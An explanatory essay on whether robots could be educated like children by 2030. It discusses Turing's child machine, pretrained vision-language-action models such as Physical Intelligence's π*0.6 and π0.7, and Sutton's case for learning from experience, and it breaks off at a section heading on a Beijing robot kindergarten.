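# Could Robots Be Educated Like Children by 2030?

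## What educating a robot like a child would require

A child machine starts out with little knowledge and a capacity to learn, and a teacher then educates it towards adult competence. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as a route to machine intelligence, and some roboticists still pursue the idea. Whether anyone could educate a robot this way by 2030 depends a good deal on what education means. Showing a household robot how to load a new dishwasher is education in some sense, and so is raising a robot in a family for ten years, but these need very different machines. A robot that can learn to load a dishwasher may still be far from able to learn from a family upbringing.

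### Turing's child machine

Turing proposed the child machine after estimating how long it would take to program a machine to do well at the imitation game, his test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He doubted that the machine would need more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so about sixty programmers might finish in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He thought this was too slow, and proposed programming only a child's mind and leaving the rest to teachers. He attributed the adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that there was little enough mechanism to program easily. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would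 take about as much work as educating a human child.

Much depends on that last assumption, for which Turing gave no argument. His sixty programmers would put in 3,000 years of labour in total, compared with 20 for one full-time teacher working for twenty years. On those figures, teaching a child machine would save labour only if it took less than 150 times as long as teaching a child.

Turing's own attempts to teach a machine were not encouraging. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganized machine" and discussed educating such machines by reward and punishment. In *Child machines*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes one that he tried to teach. Its program was incomplete, and a "pain" signal cancelled tentative instructions while a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing had no suitable computer, so he relied on people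 following rules on paper, and the machine learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

Turing also saw why reward and punishment could only be part of the method. If a teacher can communicate in no other way, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A hundred pass-or-fail attempts at loading a dishwasher provide at most a hundred yes-or-no answers, while the sentence "glasses go on the top rack" rules out a large share of the wrong arrangements at once. So Turing also wanted a language in which the teacher could give orders. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that a pupil can learn without much of the normal equipment if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

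Machine-learning researchers took up much of Turing's programme. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, works on the principle he described. His suggestion that a teacher point things out and name them resembles learning from labelled examples. Turing also expected teachers to know little about what went on inside the pupil, and Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, read that remark as anticipating a central difficulty with today's neural networks.

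Drechsler and Plump contrast Turing's idea of educating a single machine like a child with the way developers build large language models, which first acquire broad abilities and only later get most of their training in how to behave. According to Proudfoot, Turing hoped for a snowball effect, in which the more a machine had learnt, the more easily it would learn the next thing. Developers usually train a model, release it and start on its successor, rather than teach one system for years to benefit from that effect. Some researchers want to return to Turing's approach. Aydin and colleagues, whose idea of "model raising" Drechsler and Plump build on, propose ordering the training material as a school does and conveying values from the first step, though they have language models in mind, not robots.

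### Three versions of the scenario

In the weak version, an ordinary person teaches new tasks to a robot that engineers have already trained on large amounts of data. The person explains, demonstrates and corrects, and the robot retains what it learns. For example, a household robot might encounter an unfamiliar make of dishwasher. Its owner loads the machine once while the robot watches, explains that the wooden spoons stay out, and stops the robot when it tries to wedge a pan against the spray arm. The robot then loads the dishwasher properly without help, both the next evening and a month later. Although the robot is nothing like a newborn, this counts as education because the owner has taught it something lasting.

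In the middle version, a robot begins with little knowledge and acquires roughly the abilities of a two- or three-year-old through exploration and care. It would flail at first, then learn to reach for a cup, then to look for a ball that has rolled under the sofa. After two years of play with the same few adults, it would fetch the red cup when someone asked and point at a shelf to request something out of reach. This is the goal of developmental robotics, a field that builds robots meant to learn in stages as infants do.

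In the strong version, one robot would learn over years, with each stage of its education building on the last, towards general competence and socially acceptable conduct. It might spend its first year learning about the objects in one kitchen and its second learning to make simple meals. Later it would run errands, which it would do better because of what it had learned in the kitchen. On these errands it would have to queue, give way to a pushchair, and keep private what it had overheard at home.

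The names are slightly misleading because they suggest that each version builds on the one before. A pretrained robot could meet the strong version without going through anything like infancy. A laboratory could also raise a robot to the level of a toddler and find that it learns nothing further. Turing's proposal combines the middle version's starting point with the strong version's goal.

Whether a pretrained robot is the kind of pupil Turing had in mind depends on whether pretraining, the first, large-scale training of a model on general data, counts as schooling or as part of the robot's state at birth. If it counts as schooling, one can object that the robot has already had more lessons than any child. But if it stands in for what evolution gave the infant, one can argue that the robot's education begins when its owner starts teaching it chores, such as loading the dishwasher. Turing's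 proposal is compatible with the second view, since he allowed that a child machine might start with a complete system of logical inference built in.

### Conditions for an education

A robot educated like a child must learn from limited experience, because its teacher has limited time. An owner will show it how to use the dishwasher once, or perhaps three times, but not five hundred times. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) lists reasons why human teaching is limited: people lack patience, attention and memory, give ambiguous or clumsy demonstrations, and leave some things out.

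The robot then has to keep what it learns and build on it. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, which means they lose earlier skills when engineers train them on new ones. They can also suffer loss of plasticity, which means they become less able to learn anything new after long training. Forgetting alone would ruin the weak version if a lesson on the washing machine erased an earlier one on the dishwasher. The strong version requires the robot to avoid both problems for years and to apply what it has learnt to new tasks, such as using its experience with fragile cups to handle eggs.

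A demonstration is also ambiguous. When the owner sets a blue bowl in the lower rack at a slant, the lesson may concern the colour, the size, the slant or the direction of the dirty side, and a pupil with no idea of what dishwashers are for has little basis for deciding which. Understanding enough to be taught is therefore a separate requirement. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher and a wartime colleague of Turing, wanted a machine with enough grasp of language to learn from both example and instruction, and Proudfoot reports that he thought teaching would probably fail without rapport. The teacher also needs to understand the pupil. Nguyen borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the distance between what a learner can do alone and what it can do with guidance. To work in that zone, a teacher has to be able to tell where the pupil is stuck.

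A robot educated like a child would need a body that survives mistakes, because robots wear out, whereas children mostly heal when they fall. *Physical AI* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes large-scale random exploration in the physical world as generally impractical, for reasons that include slow interactions, laborious resets (someone has to put the plates back), equipment wear and safety risks. Turing wrote that a robot would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would seriously endanger ordinary citizens.

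Finally, someone has to pay for the teaching. Nguyen observes that as the number of tasks grows, a robot needs more and better demonstrations, which raises the cost of tutoring. An owner may spend ten minutes teaching a robot because the dishes need doing anyway, but a carer who spends three years with a robot toddler draws a salary, and the resulting machine can do about as much as a toddler. Unlike a child's education, a robot's can be copied, so its cost can be shared. A company could educate one robot and install the result in ten thousand, or use fleet learning, which pools the experience of many robots into one model that they all run. The saving would be largest in the strong version, where many buyers could share years of salaries, and smallest for local knowledge, such as where one family keeps its bowls.

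| Condition | Weak version | Middle version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest experience | A few demonstrations per task, on top of pretraining | Two or three years of play and care, from almost nothing | Years of lessons, at a pace that teachers can sustain |
| Keeping and building | New tasks stay and old ones survive | Each stage prepares the next, up to toddler level | Each stage prepares the next, for many years |
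| Understanding | Speech, intentions and household objects, from the first day | Very little at first; it has to develop through care | As in the weak version, plus manners and discretion |
| A durable body | Survives slips under supervision | Survives constant falls and drops | Survives years of use, or hands its learning on to a new body |
| A paid teacher | The owner, in spare minutes | Full-time carers, probably on research money | Teachers for years, or one education copied to many robots |

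The weak version requires the most understanding at the outset, and the manufacturer provides most of the experience. The middle version places heavy demands on the robot's body and, unlike the dishwasher case, requires a reason to explore when nobody has set a task. Researchers can supply one with a curiosity reward, which the learner receives for novelty or surprise rather than for completing a task. Nguyen's systems use a related signal, the learner's own measured progress, to choose what to practise and when to stop exploring and ask a tutor.

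### How engineers train robots today

Much current work on teachable robots uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Physical AI* describes at length the usual route to a working robot, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Engineers pretrain the model. They commonly start from a network that has already learnt from pictures and text on the internet, then add human video, robot recordings and simulations. Most of these sources have gaps. A video of a person opening a bottle does not contain the motor commands that would make a gripper do it.
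2. People record demonstrations by teleoperation, which means that a person steers the robot remotely while software logs the camera images and the commands. These recordings fit the robot's own body. They are also expensive, and often come from only a few environments.
3. Engineers apply imitation learning, training the robot to reproduce the recorded demonstrations. The method has a known weakness. A small error in locating a cup can bring the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered, where further errors pile up. One remedy is to let the robot run, have a person supply the right action where it goes astray, and add those corrections to the training set.
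4. The same kind of imitation continues as fine-tuning, further training of the pretrained model on a smaller and more specific set of data, for one type of robot or one family of tasks.
5. Some teams add reinforcement learning. The robot's score for an attempt rises with progress and success, falls with danger and wasted energy, and counts later events for less than earlier ones.
6. The robot goes to work, and from then on its behaviour is largely fixed until the engineers release a new version.

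A child who is corrected for putting a glass in the wrong dishwasher rack can learn from it immediately. A robot usually learns from corrections later. RECAP, the method used to train a robot model called π*0.6, includes coaching, in which a person guides or corrects the robot, verbally or by taking control, while it attempts a task. But the corrections are batched with the robot's own successes and failures, and engineers update the network between rounds of data collection, not after each action. The dishwasher's owner can't take part in this training unless the manufacturer provides a way to do so.

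Robots can adapt faster than that by keeping notes. *Physical AI* describes a system called MEM, in which the model keeps rewriting a plain-language summary of events, which is enough for tasks that need up to 15 minutes of memory. Another system, RoboTTT, adjusts a small part of the network at every time step and covers about 5 minutes, long enough to remember which plates are already loaded. A manufacturer could presumably save MEM's notes overnight, and for the rule about wooden spoons, a saved note might be enough for the weak version. A written summary seems less likely to capture the skill of easing a wet glass between two prongs.

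Continual learning is learning that continues after deployment without a full retraining, and the Shanghai team wants it tightly controlled. Engineers would find a gap in the robot's abilities, collect relevant experience, update the model offline, test old skills along with new ones, and keep the previous version in case the update goes wrong. This is sensible for a heavy machine that works near people, but it is quite unlike school, where teachers cannot return a pupil to an earlier state.

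### Four views of the prospect

People who build or study robots disagree about how much of this has to change before robots can be educated, and about how soon that could happen. Some hold that pretraining has already produced robots that an ordinary person can teach, and that the remaining work is to make them more reliable and widen what they can learn. Others think a robot must learn from the consequences of its own actions throughout its working life, because no set of human recordings can cover the situations it will meet. A third group, which includes many developmental roboticists, believes robots must grow up among people, because they expect understanding to come from having a body and being in someone's care. Rodney Brooks's humanoid robot Cog was a forerunner of this approach in the 1990s. Sceptics think 2030 is too early, because dependable hands, safe bodies and lasting learning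 will take longer to develop than the demonstrations suggest.

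## The view that pretrained robots can already be taught

Some roboticists think a robot should have general knowledge before people start teaching it, as an apprentice cook does. She already understands speech, can carry a full pan and knows that stoves burn, so the head cook can talk about the sauce. Engineers first train a model on as much general data as they can gather, and people then teach the robot the particulars of its job. On this view, Turing was right to propose teaching machines but wrong to start with a blank notebook, because the teacher would waste time on things the robot could have learnt from recordings.

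Much of this view's appeal is that pretraining could shorten lessons. Telling a robot to open a drawer takes a few words, but they are only useful if the robot can already recognise a drawer, find the handle and pull it gently. Otherwise, somebody has to demonstrate these skills many times. Once the robot has them, the teacher only needs to explain what is different about a particular kitchen. If this works well enough, the weak version requires better pretraining and a convenient way to give lessons, but no new theory of learning.

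The main example is Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that wants to build one model that can control any robot. Its π*0.6 model, from November 2025, improved through corrections and practice. Its π0.7 model, from April 2026, completed unfamiliar kitchen tasks when a person talked it through them.

### From an instruction to a movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of networks that turns a request to a robot running the model, such as to peel vegetables, into motion. One network, the high-level policy, uses the robot's view of the scene to write the next small step, such as "pick up the peeler". (A policy chooses the next action from what the robot observes.) A person can supply the step instead, which is how spoken coaching works.

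The main model receives this step as text, along with the positions of the robot's joints and pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. It can also use a few seconds of earlier pictures. The text also specifies how well to do the job. People had graded the training recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, so the engineers could include clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to be clumsy. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies a 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues trained models on growing sets of laundry recordings, and the models trained with grades kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those trained without grades could get worse.

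An instruction such as "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, so the robot can also work from a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image-generating network draws this picture in 1.25 seconds on four high-end Nvidia chips, while the robot keeps moving. The network draws a new picture whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.

π0.7 has roughly five billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of them belong to Gemma 3, an open Google model that had already been trained to connect pictures with text. Gemma 3 turns the pictures and words into an internal numerical description of the situation, which a smaller network, the action expert, uses to generate the movement.

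Engineers train the action expert to recover recorded movements from random noise. They mix the two and have the network predict the difference between them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, write the mixture as ηa + (1 − η)ω, where a is the recorded movement, ω is the noise, and η runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement).

When the robot is running, the action expert starts from pure noise and uses its predictions to turn that noise into a movement in five steps. This has an advantage over predicting the average recorded movement because there are often several good ways to do a task. For example, a robot can pick up a peeler by either end, but if it aimed for the average of those two grasps, it might miss both ends. Starting from noise lets the model produce one grasp or the other.

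The model produces a list of 50 commands, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the model produces another list from new pictures. None of this changes the model's parameters, so the robot doesn't get better at peeling by doing it.

### Instruction, coaching and practice

Physical Intelligence's post *π*0.6* (2025) compares the model's training to how a person learns to assemble boxes. Someone shows you the basics, then corrects your mistakes while you try it, and then you practise until you are good at it. The company's engineers argue that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely every time.

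Engineers first train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, and let the robot try. In some attempts, an expert teleoperator watches and takes control when something goes wrong. People also judge whether each attempt succeeded.

A robot learns little from being told only whether a whole attempt succeeded, because that doesn't show which movement was at fault. For example, if the robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, at a bad angle, it may not fail until it tries to lock the portafilter into the machine. It should then learn to change how it grasps the portafilter rather than how it locks it in.

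Amin and colleagues deal with this by training a second network, the value function, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Every time step costs one point, a successful ending costs nothing, and a failed ending carries a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the value of any moment is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The network learns to predict this number from the pictures and the instruction. The engineers then judge each action by its advantage, which measures whether things went better or worse than the network expected:

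advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after them − value before them

Suppose the network predicts 6,000 more steps, or two minutes, as the robot reaches for the portafilter. If the grasp goes well, the estimate a second later might be 5,900. The advantage is then −50 − 5,900 + 6,000 = 50, which means the robot is one second ahead of the prediction. If the grasp is crooked and the estimate rises to 7,000, the advantage is −50 − 7,000 + 6,000 = −1,050. This attributes the expected delay to the grasp, even though the robot has not yet reached the machine.

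The engineers turn these numbers into a simple label. An action is positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the new data qualifies. For folding T-shirts, which the robot did reliably but slowly, they set it so that only about 10% did. They also label every human correction positive, assuming that experts always correct well. Then they train the model on all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of the prompt. When the robot is working, they prompt the model for positive actions. Failed attempts are still useful for training, because the model learns what failure looks like and associates it with a different label.

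On espresso and a varied pile of laundry, the model successfully completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it had after demonstrations alone, and failures fell by about half. Final success rates were above 90% on everything except the varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Amin and colleagues report how much practice the robots had for three other tests.

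| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone, 360 with an expert ready to correct | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

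The robots also worked for long stretches. One folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Amin and colleagues report that another made espresso for 13 hours straight, but the company's post gives its hours as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours.

This is strong evidence that a robot can get better at a job after its general education, but weaker evidence that an owner could teach it, mainly because of the amount of practice required. Each attempt at a box could take up to ten minutes, so one round of 960 attempts could take up to 160 hours of robot time, and throughput had dropped after the first round. At one dishwasher load a day, 360 supervised attempts would take an owner almost a year.

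Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that these robots were practising to work quickly and reliably all day, whereas an owner may be content with a slow robot that loads the dishwasher. They can also point out that what one robot learns can be copied to others, so no single household has to provide all the practice.

It is harder to say how much the coaching contributed. T-shirt folding and the collar position improved without any corrections, and for boxes the robot had corrections and practice together. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not have found by itself. They expect subtler things such as speed to improve through practice rather than corrections, because taking control of the robot interrupts the task and even experts do it inconsistently.

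Other groups have used similar methods on simpler tasks. Amin and colleagues cite two earlier projects, by Zhai and colleagues and by Ghasemipour and colleagues, that also trained vision-language-action models with estimates of the time left to complete a task. Those robots moved a bowl, unfolded a mat and pushed objects around a table. So the basic idea doesn't depend on one company, although the long, fiddly tasks described here come from Physical Intelligence.

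The robot also doesn't accumulate lessons the way an apprentice does. After each round, the engineers went back to the original pretrained model and trained it on all the data for that task, because they found that this avoids drift over repeated rounds. They also trained a separate specialist model for each task, so practice with espresso did not make the robot any better with boxes.

### Talking a robot through a new appliance

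π0.7 brought the specialists back together. Ai and colleagues put recordings from the earlier specialists' practice into its training data, with grades attached, and the single model matched them on coffee, laundry and boxes without further training for each task. Lessons can evidently outlive the model that first learnt them, as long as engineers carry them over into the next one.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's post on the model, describes a test that comes closer to what an owner would do. The engineers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although they had collected no demonstrations of a robot cooking one that way. The robot made a few false starts and did part of the task, but did not finish. When a person gave it one step at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and then "open the air fryer", it did much better.

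Ai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel, which have several stages and take up to five minutes. The company's earlier models did very poorly even with a coach, because they could not follow the instructions closely enough. This supports the central claim of the pretraining view, since all the models had access to coaching and the one with better general pretraining could use it.

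A teachable robot must also follow lessons that contradict its earlier training, since households have odd rules. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking π0.7 to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin when clearing a table, although all its recordings of the task showed the opposite. It did far better than earlier models, which tended to sort the items the usual way. When the team asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, a task they had recorded only in reverse, it needed the generated pictures as well as the words. An owner who wants wooden spoons left out of the dishwasher is making a similar request on a smaller scale.

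It is debatable how new the air fryer was to the robot. After a long search, the company's engineers found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some recordings of a different robot arm in DROID, an open dataset. They considered these quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees about the DROID clip, in which the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues accept that with so much data it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen, and argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces.

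The dispute matters less for the weak version than it might seem, because an owner does not care whether the robot works out how to use the air fryer afresh or remembers something similar from a dataset. But if success depends on a close match in the training data, the robot will be much easier to teach about popular appliances than about unusual ones, where it most needs teaching. For example, it might manage an air fryer but not a grandmother's old pressure cooker.

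Press coverage also reported that the robot's success rate with the air fryer rose from 5% to 95%. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, Lucy Xiaoyang Shi, one of the researchers, said that the robot succeeded 5% of the time in an early experiment, and that the team then spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task. She blamed the initial failure on the team's poor prompting. The increase therefore came from better prompts, not from coaching the robot or from the robot learning.

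This result is encouraging about what the robot could already do, but less so about teaching it. If wording alone can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success, the teacher needs to know which wording works. The researchers took half an hour to find it, even though they had built the model. An owner might give up after a few failed attempts. But the manufacturer could collect phrasings that work and have the robot translate ordinary speech into them, which seems much easier than teaching it to use its hands.

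In the T-shirt test, Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier than the robots on which they had recorded most of their folding. They had no laundry recordings from the UR5e. With the help of generated pictures, π0.7 folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all its robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried folding a shirt with these arms. The teleoperators did somewhat better on partial progress, scoring 90.9% against π0.7's 85.6%.

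The robot also used a different technique. People steering the smaller robots often approach the cloth with a tilted gripper, but π0.7 lowered the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suits the larger arms better. This suggests that a robot's skills could be kept when its body wears out or its owner buys a newer model, though the test is not an example of education because nobody taught the robot anything during it. Keeping skills across bodies would also help the strong version, since a robot arm is unlikely to last through a ten-year upbringing.

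### How much an owner could teach

In the weak version, the teacher is an ordinary person. The coaches for π*0.6 were expert teleoperators, who had to take over two robot arms and recover from a mistake. Most owners could not do this, and they would also need the equipment. Spoken coaching takes much less skill. Ai and colleagues describe the coach only as a human supervisor, and their experiments measure how well the robot follows instructions, not how well a newcomer can give them. Shi's half-hour suggests that the newcomer's skill could matter as much as the robot's.

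π0.7 did keep some of its spoken lessons. After a person had coached the robot through a task several times, the engineers used the instructions to fine-tune a high-level policy, the network that writes out the next step. The robot could then do the task without a coach. Across five tasks it performed roughly as well alone as it had with a person talking, and the engineers did not have to record any new movements by teleoperation. Of all these results, this one comes closest to the dishwasher lesson. A person explained a job in words, and the robot could later do it alone.

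However, the robot kept only the order of the steps. The high-level policy learnt to give the instruction "open the air fryer" at the right moment, and the main model already had the skill to carry it out. This is enough for many household lessons, because the owner mostly wants to explain what goes where and in which order. It would not help a robot that keeps chipping glasses because it pushes too hard. Telling that robot to be gentle works only if pretraining has given it a gentler way to push. Otherwise, somebody has to supply better movements or let it practise, and both require going back to the laboratory.

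Engineers also did the training that made the lesson last. A product could do this automatically, perhaps overnight, but these experiments don't test that, and they offer little evidence about whether the tenth lesson would interfere with the first. A single air fryer task can't settle the larger problem of whether networks can keep learning without forgetting.

The developers report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it saw in training, but between 60% and 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar ones with an unfamiliar robot. Owners would want to teach new tasks, and they will not keep a robot for long if it botches one dishwasher load in four. Ai and colleagues hope to close the gap with more detailed spoken coaching or with practice on the new task. Amin and colleagues report that the earlier model still needed people to judge its attempts, step in, and put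 everything back in place before the next try. It also explored little beyond what it already tended to do.

All the main figures come from Physical Intelligence's tests of its own models, and the company has an interest in the results. Outsiders are getting better ways to check them. On 13 October 2026, the company announced a trial service that lets other developers upload data, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots over the internet. This is the first chance for outsiders to fine-tune these newer models, but it requires a robot and recorded data, so it doesn't let someone at home teach a robot a chore on the spot.

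For chores that consist of familiar movements in a new order, the results demonstrate most of the weak version in the laboratory. A robot can take in the lesson through speech, and training can make it last. Developers still need to automate that training and find out whether ordinary people can coach, but it looks as though a determined company could do both in a few years. However, neither model learnt a new movement by watching someone do it once, which is how the dishwasher's owner was supposed to teach the robot. The models learnt new movements through teleoperation and hundreds of practice attempts, which an owner cannot provide.

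## The view that robots must learn from their own experience

Physical Intelligence's robots got better at assembling boxes by practising, but engineers decided when they practised and trained the model between rounds. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who received the 2024 Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, thinks a robot should keep learning from the consequences of whatever it does for as long as it runs. Many of those who share this view have ties to the University of Alberta in Canada, where Sutton works.

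### The case against copying people

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that large language models learn what a person did in a given situation, with the implication that they should do the same. The examples don't show whether the person was right. In reinforcement learning, a good action is one that leads to reward, so the machine can check what it has learnt against what happens next. Sutton's point also applies to robots that learn by imitation. A robot can copy the way people load a dishwasher without any measure of whether the plates come out clean. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 did have a measure of success, but only during training.

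Sutton also argues that nobody can teach movement purely by example, because nobody knows which commands the learner's muscles need. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from 2026, his former student Javed illustrates this with the word "Paris". If Javed moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out, so he has to find out for himself how to say the word with his own body. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build machines that learn this way.

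Sutton's main example is infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes about without any adult showing them which movements to make. Patel objected that children copy sounds and later whole skills. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic without copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but considers copying a small addition to trial and error, and he pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

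The idea that schooling hardly matters is an odd basis for a plan to educate robots, but Sutton's position leaves room for instruction. Turing wanted his child machine to understand orders because rewards and punishments convey so little, and a dishwasher's owner would much rather explain the rule about wooden spoons than wait for the robot to discover it. Sutton calls language and learning from others extremely important, and Javed expects human culture to be part of a machine's experience. The robot would hear a spoken instruction as part of that experience and learn what happens when it follows the instruction.

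Patel also asked why a machine shouldn't start by imitating people and then improve through experience, which is roughly what π*0.6 did. Sutton replied that this could work in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get attached to human knowledge and then lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. His argument, which he also made in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", is based on the history of AI, and he admitted that he was speculating about the researchers' psychology.

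In the later interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed sound more accommodating. Javed has no objection to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. This brings them closer to robot companies, many of which also want robots to learn from experience eventually. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes companies that first collect data from people and hope robots will later generate more while doing useful work.

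But Javed doesn't think engineers can simply add his methods to an existing model. The methods would also learn how to learn, so he would train a new model with them from the start. If he is right, the companies may have to replace their current models, though they can keep them and still get much of what he wants if ordinary updates work well enough.

### The big world hypothesis

Defenders of pretraining can reply that with enough recordings, a robot will eventually have seen something similar to whatever it meets. Sutton and Javed reject this because of their big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes it as the claim that in many decision-making problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a robot with its computer. Sutton and Javed expect this to remain true as computers improve,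 because the world becomes more complex too. For instance, no machine could fully model another machine as complex as itself, and the world will contain many such machines.

Sutton thinks a robot can't stop learning, mainly because the world is too big for it to model exactly. It has to rely on rough approximations, so it should fit them to the part of the world where it is. Because its capacity is limited, it may do better to know one family's kitchen well than a thousand kitchens slightly. When the family moves or buys a new dishwasher, those approximations go out of date and the robot has to learn again.

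He and Javed criticise simulators on similar grounds. A simulation written by engineers will leave out things like the wear in a particular robot's motors, and improves only when someone notices the error. They want the robot to learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. When their interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had worked on the simulation. He also wants to solve problems that don't justify a large team. His reply is convincing for unusual jobs but less convincing for common chores, because a company that expects to sell millions of household robots can afford a large team to simulate dishwashers.

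*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. As engineers ask larger models to solve more tasks, fewer solutions fit every task, so the models may converge on the same picture of reality. A large enough model could then work in an unfamiliar kitchen without further training. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* tries to strengthen the case for Sutton and Javed's view. It treats the agent as part of the environment, which limits the agent no matter how much capacity it has.

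The big world hypothesis could be true and still matter little for household robots. Human cooks can't know everything about the world either, but they can start work in a new kitchen without much trouble. A robot's approximations only need to be good enough for the job. Jin, in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, describes a case where they were not. His team wanted a pretrained grasping model to avoid obstacles that were absent from its training, so they steered its movements away from collisions as it generated them. Gentle steering moved the arm too little, while strong steering distorted the movement into one unlike any the model had learnt.

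Jin, of the University of Alberta, and his team found a better way to steer the model, but he concludes that steering can only shift a movement the model already has, not create a missing one. Spoken coaching of π0.7 had the same limit. Jin thinks that pretraining gives robots a useful start but that their abilities must then grow through experience. His models were small, as he notes, so a larger one might have contained the movement that his lacked.

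### A robot that learns to play Atari

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) tested learning from experience on a very simple robot. The team, from Keen Technologies, the University of Alberta and the Openmind Research Institute, built a device with three motors that moves an ordinary Atari joystick and presses its button. A camera films the game on a five-inch screen, where square markers beside the picture show when the robot gains or loses a point. The set-up costs less than $1,000.

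The robot starts with no demonstrations and learns by repeating a loop:

1. The camera records the screen 30 times a second.
2. A neural network estimates how much reward would follow each of 18 joystick actions. The robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but about one time in 64 it picks at random, so that it sometimes tries things it would otherwise avoid.
3. The motors move the joystick. Displaying the picture, capturing it and moving the stick take about 165 milliseconds, similar to human reaction time, and the game doesn't wait.
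4. The software reads the reward from the markers.
5. It adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to what happened. It does this about seven times a second, using a few recent moments and some older ones from memory.

A good move in Pong may not win a point until later, so the software adds up the rewards from the next 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds, and includes an estimate of what will follow:

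target = r₁ + 0.99r₂ + 0.99²r₃ + … + 0.99¹¹r₁₂ + 0.99¹²V

r₁ is the reward in the next frame, r₂ is the reward in the one after, and V is the network's estimate of future reward after the twelfth frame. Multiplying by 0.99 for each frame of delay makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network estimated 0.2 for moving the paddle up, the robot won a point in the tenth frame, and V is 0.1. The target is then 0.91 + 0.09, or about 1, so the software raises the estimate for moving up in that situation. Because the target includes V, a point also affects the estimates for moves made well before it, over many repetitions.

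Javed and colleagues ran this on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours at a time. They repeated each game at least four times. The robot learnt in every game, and nobody had to step in during the runs, which took about 145 hours.

They then moved what the robot had learnt in six hours to a second robot of the same design, with a different joystick. The second robot played worse in all six games. In Pong, it moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the team let it keep learning in two of the games, it improved. This supports Javed's point about pronouncing "Paris", since even two robots of the same design needed slightly different movements.

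The Atari result also complicates the idea of educating one robot and copying what it learned to ten thousand others, since each copy might have to adjust to its own body. Sutton thinks people will copy experienced robots and let the copies keep learning. But the result doesn't show that every robot needs to learn on its own body. After training on recordings from several kinds of robot, π0.7 could fold shirts with an unfamiliar pair of arms. The Atari robot had only used one body, and small timing errors matter more in Pong than in folding laundry.

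The experiment is much simpler than housework. The robot has 18 possible actions, it can't fall over, and the markers register every point immediately. A household robot may wait two hours to find out whether the plates are clean, and someone has to decide what counts as clean. Javed and colleagues did not compare their method with imitation or simulation, though they suggest that others use the platform to do so. But they showed that a cheap robot can learn from scratch in the real world for days without supervision.

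### The robot kindergarten in Beijing

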